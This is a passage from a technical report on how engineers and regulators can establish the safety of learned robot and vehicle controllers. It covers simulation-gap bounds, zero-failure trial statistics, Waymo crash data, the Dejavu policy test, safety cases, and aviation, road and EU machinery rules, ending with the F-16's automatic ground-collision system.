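The constant ε is an assumed limit on how much the real machine differs from the average simulator, and adding simulators does not reduce it. The paper's measure of this difference is infinite if the real machine can do something that none of the simulators allows. The proof therefore assumes that the gap is small, which is largely what a safety assessor would want to establish.

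Some evidence suggests that the penalty can work even when the simulators share an error. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car without forces between the tyres and the road, then tested it in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only one of the four methods compared that met the limit. One plausible reason is that the simulators' predictions differ most where the machine is sensitive to small changes, which is often where a missing force matters most. In a simulated task with a pole on a cart, for example, predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright and the cart pushed hard. But an error such as a misaligned camera can matter just as much in states where the simulators' predictions match.

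Engineers could also widen the range of simulators. In another simulated test, As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and plain randomisation still broke the limit. With SPiDR, a wider range increases the disagreement and therefore the penalty. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes SPiDR's original range as very limited, and warns that a wide range can make the penalty so conservative that it hinders learning. A designer has to choose a range wide enough to include the real machine but narrow enough for the policy to learn, without knowing the real machine's exact parameters.

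### Measuring the gap on the machine

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) had already measured the gap on real robots before these papers appeared, in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its new position and heading were from a simple model's prediction. They used the largest error in the sample as the bound.

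For small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely, the largest of 600 measured errors was 0.198. This gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of errors measured in the same way will be no larger. For a four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave 95% confidence that at least 97% of errors would be no larger than the largest one measured.

Akella and colleagues then chose controllers that worked in simulation with random errors up to the measured size. On hardware, the wheeled robots completed all 40 of their runs among obstacles and the four-legged robot completed all 10.

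Their measurement captures the combined effect of contact, delay and motor limits on each step, even if nobody has modelled these separately. It does not cover sensing, because they treated the measured state as the true one. It gives one number for all states and actions, unlike the simulation-gap function, so that number has to be large enough to cover nearly the worst case. The number is 0.198, in a mixture of metres and radians, which is almost twice the largest movement the wheeled robot's model can make in a step.

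The bound also applies to a single step, and a robot had up to 200 steps to reach its goal. If each error independently had a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, all 200 would do so 37% of the time. In the simulated tests, the errors pointed in random directions and partly cancelled out. A real robot that always pulls slightly to the left would drift much further. The 99.5% also applies to random commands at random positions, not to the commands of a controller that steers around obstacles.

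The gap can also change from place to place. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that the measured difference between a simulator and a real four-legged robot was repeatable in one environment but differed between environments. Engineers would therefore have to measure the gap again for each kind of floor or terrain. They would also have to check during operation, as Fisac and colleagues did in flight, that the machine still moves as predicted.

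Tangri and Calliess (2026) object in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy it produces. They instead test each new policy against data from the real machine before the policy takes control.

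## How much real-world testing does a safety claim need?

The zero-failure formula that Lin and Bansal apply to simulated runs also works for trials on real machines. If a robot fails in a fraction p of independent trials, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that engineers can't rule out with 95% confidence after n clean trials:

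p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this formula to some hardware tests from earlier sections, on the generous assumption that every trial was clean and independent.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Hardware test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | SPiDR on the model race car |
| 8 | 31% | Recoveries of the full-size race car in the rain |
| 10 | 26% | Akella and colleagues' four-legged robot |
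| 30 | 9.5% | Tokmak and colleagues' pendulum |
| 40 | 7.2% | Akella and colleagues' wheeled robots |
| 300 | 1% | None |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | None |

The real failure rates may be far lower, but these trials can't show it. For a larger number of trials n, the bound is close to 3/n if none fail, so engineers need about ten times as many trials to support a bound one-tenth as large. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 if one trial fails.

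### When ten trials count as one

Trials on real robots are rarely independent. Ten runs in one afternoon share a battery, a floor and a camera calibration. If the robot slips only on cold floors, ten runs on a warm floor amount to one observation about floors. For n = 1, the formula gives a bound of 95%.

Bhave and Khound ran 576 simulated flights without a collision, which would put the collision rate below 0.5% if the flights were independent. But there were 12 flights on each of 48 maps. If the obstacle layout largely decides the outcome, there are effectively only 48 observations, and the bound rises to 6%. Bhave and Khound had also used half of the maps while developing the controller, and using only the other 24 raises the bound to 12%. All the flights used the same trained network, so they give almost no information about how safe a retrained one would be.

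The effective number of trials usually lies between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With 12 flights per map and ρ = 0.2, the 576 flights count as 180, which gives a bound of 1.7%. Engineers with little robot time therefore learn more by spreading trials over machines, days and places than by repeating one set-up.

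### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars, counting each mile as a trial. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

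That is the best case. A fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release through test driving alone.

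Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of the project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance can't explain this difference, since a 95% confidence interval around 3 crashes reaches only about 9. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

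TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that supports the same conclusion. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 3 deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have at most one death in that distance about a fifth of the time, so a single death would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

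Waymo's figures also cover only surface streets, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger who could be hurt. These empty miles probably explain only a small part of the reduction, because Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which one deployed fell by 82% too.

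The total also pools many software versions, which is a bigger problem for an assessor. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and a version only as safe as they are would still have a 12% chance of having none. By the time a fleet has driven enough miles to judge one version, the company may have replaced it. The fleet also had to carry passengers to produce this record, so no company can have such evidence before its first release.

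### Testing the premises instead

A certificate can reduce the testing because it lets engineers ask whether its premises hold instead of waiting for crashes. Suppose a car's safe region guarantees that it will stop in time if three things are true: it decelerates at 7 m/s² or more, its brakes respond within 0.2 s, and its position and speed estimates stay within stated errors. If the proof is correct, then

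P(crash) ≤ P(at least one premise fails)

This does not reduce the testing needed if engineers only record whether all the premises held in each run. They would still need 2,995 clean runs to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The test would also be harder to pass, because a car can brake too weakly many times without hitting anything.

Measuring how far each quantity is from its limit reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the car decelerates at 8 m/s² on average over many stops, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The limit of 7 is then five standard deviations away. If deceleration follows a bell curve, it falls below the limit about 3 times in 10 million stops, a rate too low to establish by counting crashes. This estimate depends heavily on the bell curve, and one fitted to stops on dry roads leaves out rare events such as a patch of oil. If engineers know only the mean and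 the standard deviation, the strongest general upper bound on the probability of falling below the limit is 1/(1 + 5²), or 3.8%.

Engineers can test for such events directly by braking on wet plates, with worn pads and a full load, hundreds of times a week and far from any obstacle. The results still apply when the task policy changes, because a new route planner doesn't alter the brakes. Crash-free miles are evidence about the software that was driving at the time, so they count for less after such a change.

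For a typical safe region, engineers need to measure at least these quantities:

- the error of the dynamics model, especially near the edge and under the fallback policy,
- the error and age of the state estimate,
- the delay between the monitor's decision and the motors' response, and
- how often the fallback takes over successfully when the machine is at the edge.

Measurements like these can reveal problems in runs without collisions. In every batch of Bhave and Khound's simulated quadrotor flights, the barrier value fell below zero at some point, which the theory rules out. Between one and seven flights per batch entered the 40 cm margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm. The theory assumes that the controller adjusts the motors continuously, but the controller held each command for 0.05 s. Braking and an uncertified check kept the drone from colliding, so the collision count alone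 would not have revealed that this assumption was violated.

Engineers can check only the assumptions they have thought of, so they still need to test the whole machine, even if they run too few trials to establish a low failure rate.

### Dejavu: testing a policy before it drives

Dejavu, the test that Tangri and Calliess propose, needs a baseline policy that is already running on the real machine and known to be safe. Engineers train a candidate replacement in a simulator. Unsafe events have a cost, as in SPiDR, and the candidate may take over only if its expected total cost on the real machine is below a limit.

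Dejavu estimates a candidate policy's risk by reweighting drives made under a baseline policy. Both policies choose their actions at random, with known probabilities. Suppose the baseline brakes gently half the time at each of two steps, and the candidate does so 60% of the time. A drive scores 1 if the car gets too close to an obstacle, which happens only if it brakes gently at both steps, and 0 otherwise. In the 25% of baseline drives that score 1, Dejavu multiplies the score by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at each step, which gives (0.6/0.5)² = 1.44. The average weighted score across all drives is 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36, which equals the candidate's own risk of 0.6². The calculation uses no simulator, because all the drives took place on the real machine.

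The baseline must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. A fallback that always brakes fully would provide no data about gentler braking.

**A bound for every sample size.** Engineers would like to stop collecting data as soon as they have enough. An ordinary 95% bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so someone who checks it after every batch and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Dejavu avoids this with a betting scheme. It scales each episode's weighted cost Y to lie between 0 and 1, and the cost limit becomes m on the same scale. An imaginary bettor starts with a capital of 1, which each episode multiplies by

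1 + λ(m − Y)

where the bettor sets the stake λ before seeing the episode. If the true average cost is m or higher, these bets are fair at best, and the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues. A capital of 20 is therefore enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the average cost is below the limit. With m = 0.5, λ = 1 and Y = 0.2 in every episode, the capital grows by 30% each time and passes 20 after 12 episodes.

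If every update had a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe policy, a machine with many updates would probably receive one eventually. Dejavu therefore divides a single error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1 however many updates follow. For a budget of 7.5%, the first three shares are 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.625%. Dejavu reserves part of each share for further candidates, which engineers can test on the same data if the first one fails. When a candidate passes, the error allowed for its test can be reused for the next test. This reuse is valid because a correct pass uses none of the allowance, and a wrong one would already have broken the lifetime guarantee.

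The test remains valid with a poor simulator, but it can take much longer. If the limit is 5, a candidate whose real cost is 3 has a slack of 2. If an optimistic simulator instead produces a candidate whose real cost is 4, the slack is only 1, and the test needs roughly two to four times as many episodes. An unsafe candidate has no slack, so it can pass only through the kind of error that the budget covers.

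#### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

Dejavu can need a lot of data. In one benchmark, a simulated robot had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. The weights could multiply costs by up to 2.7, so an episode's weighted cost could in principle reach 272, while the cost limit was 5. On the scale from 0 to 1, that limit is only 0.018, and the bettor's capital grows by less than 1% per episode at best. Even a candidate with no cost would need about 430 episodes of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. The complete sequence of updates used 9.57 million steps on average. A real robot making 20 decisions a second would have to run continuously for about five and a half days to take that many steps.

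The proof assumes that the dynamics stay fixed, that episodes are independent and start from the same distribution of states, and that the weights never exceed a known maximum. Worn tyres violate the first assumption, and a delivery robot that works all day without a reset violates the second. Tangri and Calliess list both problems as limitations of the method.

The assumption about weights did not fully hold even in the paper's experiments, so the guarantee as proved does not cover them. Dejavu cuts off any weight above the maximum, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The average weight after the cut should be 1, but it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks. If it were 0.80 at every step of the running task, the paper's formula would allow the estimated cost to be up to 20 too low, which is four times the limit. The actual error is probably much smaller, because large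 weights take many steps to build up and early steps count most.

Over 20 repetitions of each benchmark, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its budget and earned more reward than SPiDR or an older testing method. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe policies. The "production" machines were all simulators with altered settings, such as motors 10–30% stronger than in training, so the experiments test the statistics but not the assumptions about real machines.

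Like SPiDR's, the guarantee limits only the expected cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one out of every 200 episodes meets the limit.

### Testing near the edge

Tests near the predicted edge of a safe region show whether the edge is in the right place. Suppose a car is predicted to need 25 m to stop before an obstacle. Braking tests at 100 m and 5 m are uninformative, because the car will stop in the first and crash in the second, so the test should be near 25 m. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to industrial plants. They vary conditions such as sensor noise and delay, score the policy's performance in each simulated run, and fit a Gaussian process to the scores to predict performance under other conditions. For the next run, they choose conditions that are likely in operation and whose predicted score is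 uncertain and close to the pass mark.

The search took 152 simulated runs per policy, while three other methods took 185 to 320. Of the policies approved for deployment, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. When the evidence was inconclusive, the plant kept its conventional controller.

Tests chosen this way can't directly give a failure rate. A machine that fails 40 of 100 tests near the edge may still fail in only 1% of its normal operation. Jang and colleagues therefore calibrate their decisions on separate runs drawn from the expected operating conditions, using 500 other policies. They consider 500 runs per policy enough for reliable labels. The figure of 152 excludes these simulated runs, which would total 250,000, too many to perform on a physical robot.

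The guarantee holds only for the simulator and for operating conditions similar to those assumed. When conditions shifted by 30%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. The tests used a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant. For robots, the method is more promising for choosing which few hardware trials to run than for estimating failure rates.

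### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Engineers can also use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run the same starting conditions on the robot and in the simulator, and calculate

real average ≈ average of all simulated runs + average difference in the paired runs

Suppose a robot's closest distance to an obstacle averages 1.5 m over 10,000 simulated runs. In 20 paired runs, the real robot comes 0.10 m closer on average than the simulated one, so the corrected estimate is 1.4 m. If the distance has a standard deviation of 0.40 m across runs, but the paired difference has a standard deviation of only 0.05 m, this estimate is as precise as one from about 1,100 real runs. A simulator with a large but consistent error works well here, because the error can be estimated from the paired runs and subtracted.

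Tangri and Calliess considered a related correction for Dejavu, in which a cost model trained in simulation reduces the noise in the real data. They rejected it because it triples the range of values the test has to allow for, which can increase the data needed by more than the reduced noise saves. An earlier method by Katdare and colleagues (2023) combines simulated and real data to evaluate a policy, but it has to learn how much weight to give each simulated state.

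The correction helps much less with rare crashes. If neither the robot nor the simulator crashes in any of 20 paired runs, every difference is zero. By the zero-failure formula, up to 14% of runs could still be ones where the robot crashes and the simulator doesn't. Another million simulated runs would not lower that figure.

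## What would a safety assessor or regulator need to see?

An assessor approves a whole product for a stated use, so the manufacturer starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone and rate the severity and likelihood of each. A safe region that prevents collisions addresses one item on that list, but a warehouse robot might also drop its load, trap a hand or catch fire while charging.

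The manufacturer then writes down the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the machine is meant to work in. It also builds a safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the machine is acceptably safe in those conditions. Approval also depends on change control, which determines which changes to the machine or its software need new evidence, and on monitoring in service, which shows whether the safety case still holds after release.

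### From floor conditions to state variables

A design domain uses terms that a site manager can check, such as "dry concrete" or "no running", whereas a safe region consists of states, such as distances and speeds. To link them, engineers must work out how each written condition limits a quantity used to calculate the region, and then test that limit.

Suppose a robot carries shelves through a warehouse at up to 2 m/s and detects people with a laser scanner. The figures are invented, except for the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which is commonly used in machine safety standards.

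| Condition in the design domain | What it sets in the calculation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, sealed concrete and loads up to 200 kg | Braking of at least 1.7 m/s² on level ground | Braking tests with a full load on the worst permitted floor |
| Slopes up to 2% | Up to 0.2 m/s² less braking | Floor survey |
| People walk but do not run | A person approaches at up to 1.6 m/s | Site rules, and observation of whether people follow them |
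| No glass walls or direct sunlight | The scanner detects a person at 6 m or more | Detection tests with dark clothing and partly hidden people |

The robot must come to rest before a person walking towards it can reach it. If its brakes respond within 0.2 s and its distance measurement is wrong by at most 0.1 m, the distance it needs at 2 m/s is

0.4 m (delay) + 1.33 m (braking) + 2.45 m (person walking) + 0.1 m (error) ≈ 4.3 m

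The scanner's 6 m range is therefore enough. If a leaking roof halves the braking to 0.75 m/s², the distance rises to 7.8 m, and the robot may detect the person too late. It would have to slow to about 1.6 m/s before reaching the wet floor. The robot can have the same distance and speed on both floors, so its state does not show whether the region still applies.

The written terms of the design domain also miss some conditions. A scrap of plastic wrap can make a wheel slip even on dry, sealed concrete. It is safer to define the domain by what the tests measured, for example by requiring a minimum floor friction and regular sweeping.

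### A worked argument for the warehouse robot

The main claim in this illustrative argument is that the robot will have stopped before it touches a person, anywhere in its design domain. Engineers learned a model of the robot's braking behaviour from data and used it to calculate the safe region. The main claim depends on six others, and the safe region supports only some of them.

| Claim | Support from the learned region | Other evidence needed |
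|---|---|---|
| The region is correct for the model | Yes, through its proof or statistical test | An independent check of the proof and of the constants in the software |
| The model covers the machine | Partial, through error bounds fitted to braking data | Tests on several robots, with different loads, floors and wear |
| The state estimate is accurate | None | Tests of the scanner and the position and speed measurements |
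| The monitor acts in time | None | Worst-case timing on the robot's own computer |
| The fallback works | None | Brake tests with deliberate faults, including a power cut |
| The robot detects that it has left the design domain | Partial, by comparing predicted and measured braking | Tests of floor sensors and site procedures |

The second claim is easy to overestimate when a company sells a whole fleet. If one robot produced all the training data, the error bounds describe that robot. They may be narrow and correct for it but wrong for a robot with wheels from another supplier.

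Even where the region supplies no evidence, it can give the assessor a limit to test against. A region that begins at 4.3 m is correct only if the computer applies the brakes within 0.2 s, so 0.2 s is the limit for the timing test. Each extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.36 m to the required distance, because the robot and the person both keep moving. If a busy computer takes 0.4 s, the robot needs 5.0 m, and the region wrongly counts distances between 4.3 m and 5.0 m as safe.

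The assessor would also have to ask whether stopping is a safe fallback. A stopped robot can block a fire exit, or a forklift driver may run into it from behind.

The last claim is probably the hardest to support, and a better proof of the first claim does not make up for weak evidence here. As with the car on a wet road, comparing predicted and measured braking may reveal the change too late. A moisture sensor or a rule that staff close wet aisles could give an earlier warning, but the manufacturer would need evidence that these work too.

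### Aircraft: which side of the boundary is learned?

The standard closest to a deployment envelope is from aviation: ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM still lists as active. It describes an architecture in which trusted components monitor an "unassured" function, meaning one not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and take over when necessary. ASTM presents this run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring the function itself at design time.

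A learned policy fits well as the unassured function in this architecture. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied the 2017 edition this way.

A learned region is harder to fit into the ASTM framework because it determines when the trusted components take over, so it must be trusted too. ASTM requires those components to meet the assurance level set in the aircraft's safety assessment. A proof over every state would help justify the boundary, but design assurance also covers how engineers specified, built and checked the software. A low measured failure rate alone would therefore not qualify a neural barrier.

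An employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the reasoning behind the 2021 revision of the standard. That suggests regulators take the approach seriously, but a manufacturer who follows the standard still needs approval for the particular aircraft.

European rules for learned components are at an earlier stage. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that this first proposal concerns AI that assists people or works with them, and that a second, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised learning, which includes fitting a dynamics model to measurements, but a drone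 that flies without human involvement is outside its scope.

In a 2026 paper, EASA calls for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and control of the system's configuration. A learned safe region could supply some of the robustness evidence, but it couldn't show that the training data represent the operational domain, because its error bounds depend on those data.

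### Road vehicles: a safety case instead of a pass mark

In June 2026, countries adopted two UN rules on automated driving, UN Regulation No 185 and Global Technical Regulation No 26. They were not yet in force in early December. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Countries that apply Regulation No 185 will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a separate agreement without mutual recognition.

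According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore include a learned region in its evidence, but would still have to show that the whole car poses no unreasonable risk. The tests must also meet credibility criteria, so a region checked only in simulation would need evidence that the simulator is credible.

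In October 2026, officials were still working out how to apply the rules. In papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom raised open questions about what a car should do and record after it leaves its design domain. Japan proposed a review of systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the model's behaviour or find the cause of a crash. A filter with a simple braking formula could ease that concern because investigators can repeat the calculation to see why it intervened, whereas a neural barrier would be much harder to examine.

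The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, including data, testing and changes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. Such an audit could make frequent updates to a region practical. It would not show that a particular enlarged region is correct, so the company would still need to test each update.

A learned envelope could be most useful for monitoring in service. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a score of 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. A score of 0.883 means that distance indicates more danger in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The stopping margin of a safe region combines distance and speed, so it might also work as a warning sign. A fleet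 would record small margins far more often than crashes, so tracking them would reveal a problem sooner.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and has listed safety cases as a possible chapter. The public comment period is due to close in July 2027.

Carmakers also follow industry standards, each of which covers a different part of the problem:

- ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. A safe region can specify when the car must brake, but it can't show that the brakes still work after a computer or sensor fails.
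- ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. A learned region can allow for known conditions that affect braking. The manufacturer must also look for unknown ones, about which a learned model may have no data.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its data, training and testing. The region's error bounds and training records would be relevant evidence, but the manufacturer would have to justify the choice of data separately.
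- UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. It sets no performance threshold. A learned region could support one branch of the argument, while maintenance, human behaviour and independent assessment would need their own evidence.

### Machines that keep learning

The warehouse robot is not a road vehicle, so in the EU it will fall under the new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as such systems when they are built into a machine.

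Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The Regulation's recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions, so a fixed braking formula needs no outside assessment on these grounds. A safe region that the robot updates during operation almost certainly needs one. The case of a neural barrier trained and then frozen before deployment is unclear, because it can no longer evolve but nobody programmed its boundary by hand.

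The requirement applies only to systems that ensure safety functions. If a learned policy chooses the robot's route and a conventional filter prevents collisions, the policy probably needs no outside assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learned components out of the filter.

For a region that changes in service, the most important provision is the European Union's requirement that manufacturers set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that switches to a smaller, verified region after a wheel slips could probably comply. To let the robot enlarge its region, the manufacturer would have to show in advance that no enlargement the software permits could be hazardous.

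Manufacturers can plan for some changes, because the risk assessment must cover foreseen software updates and the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. An unplanned change counts as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. A warehouse owner who retrained the safe region for heavier loads that the manufacturer had not foreseen could take on this duty.

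A learned envelope could help with other requirements. A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and a filter can enforce the limits on movement. The machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for a year. A log of each intervention, with the state and margin at the time, would provide some of that data.

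Other requirements need separate engineering. A mobile robot must brake safely with any load, at any speed, and on any floor or slope the manufacturer allows. It must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, a human supervisor must be able to stop the robot remotely, and the robot must not operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

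In July 2026, the European Union removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that would have directly applied the full requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move, because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that how much protection changes will depend on the new requirements. It adds that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, so manufacturers have no agreed test for a learned safety function under it.

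ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the workplaces where companies install them. One accepted way for an arm to share space with people is to keep a minimum distance from them, calculated from the person's approach, the robot's reaction and stopping distances, and the measurement errors. The 4.3 m calculation uses the same idea. A learned model might justify a shorter distance when the arm carries a light load, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the safety hardware tolerates faults. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers the robot's moving base.

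### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has relied on an automatic recovery function, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to protect its F-16 pilots since 2014. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the jet has almost no room left to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. In robotics terms, it is a predictive safety filter with a single fallback.

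The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They would stop trusting a system that pulled up during normal flying, and might switch it off.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the jet dived towards the ground. The system pulled it up while the instructor was still calling on the student to recover. Saves like this are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but calculating the failure rate also requires knowing how many times the system should have acted and did not.

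The F-16's designers engineered its envelope using a well-tested model of the aircraft, one familiar manoeuvre and years of flight tests. Their success is a precedent for letting a computer take over at a calculated boundary, but not for letting a machine learn where that boundary lies.

No manufacturer or authority appears to have publicly reported approval of a robot, road vehicle or aircraft whose safety case relies on a learned safe region. Companies seldom publish complete safety cases, so such a product could exist without the public knowing.
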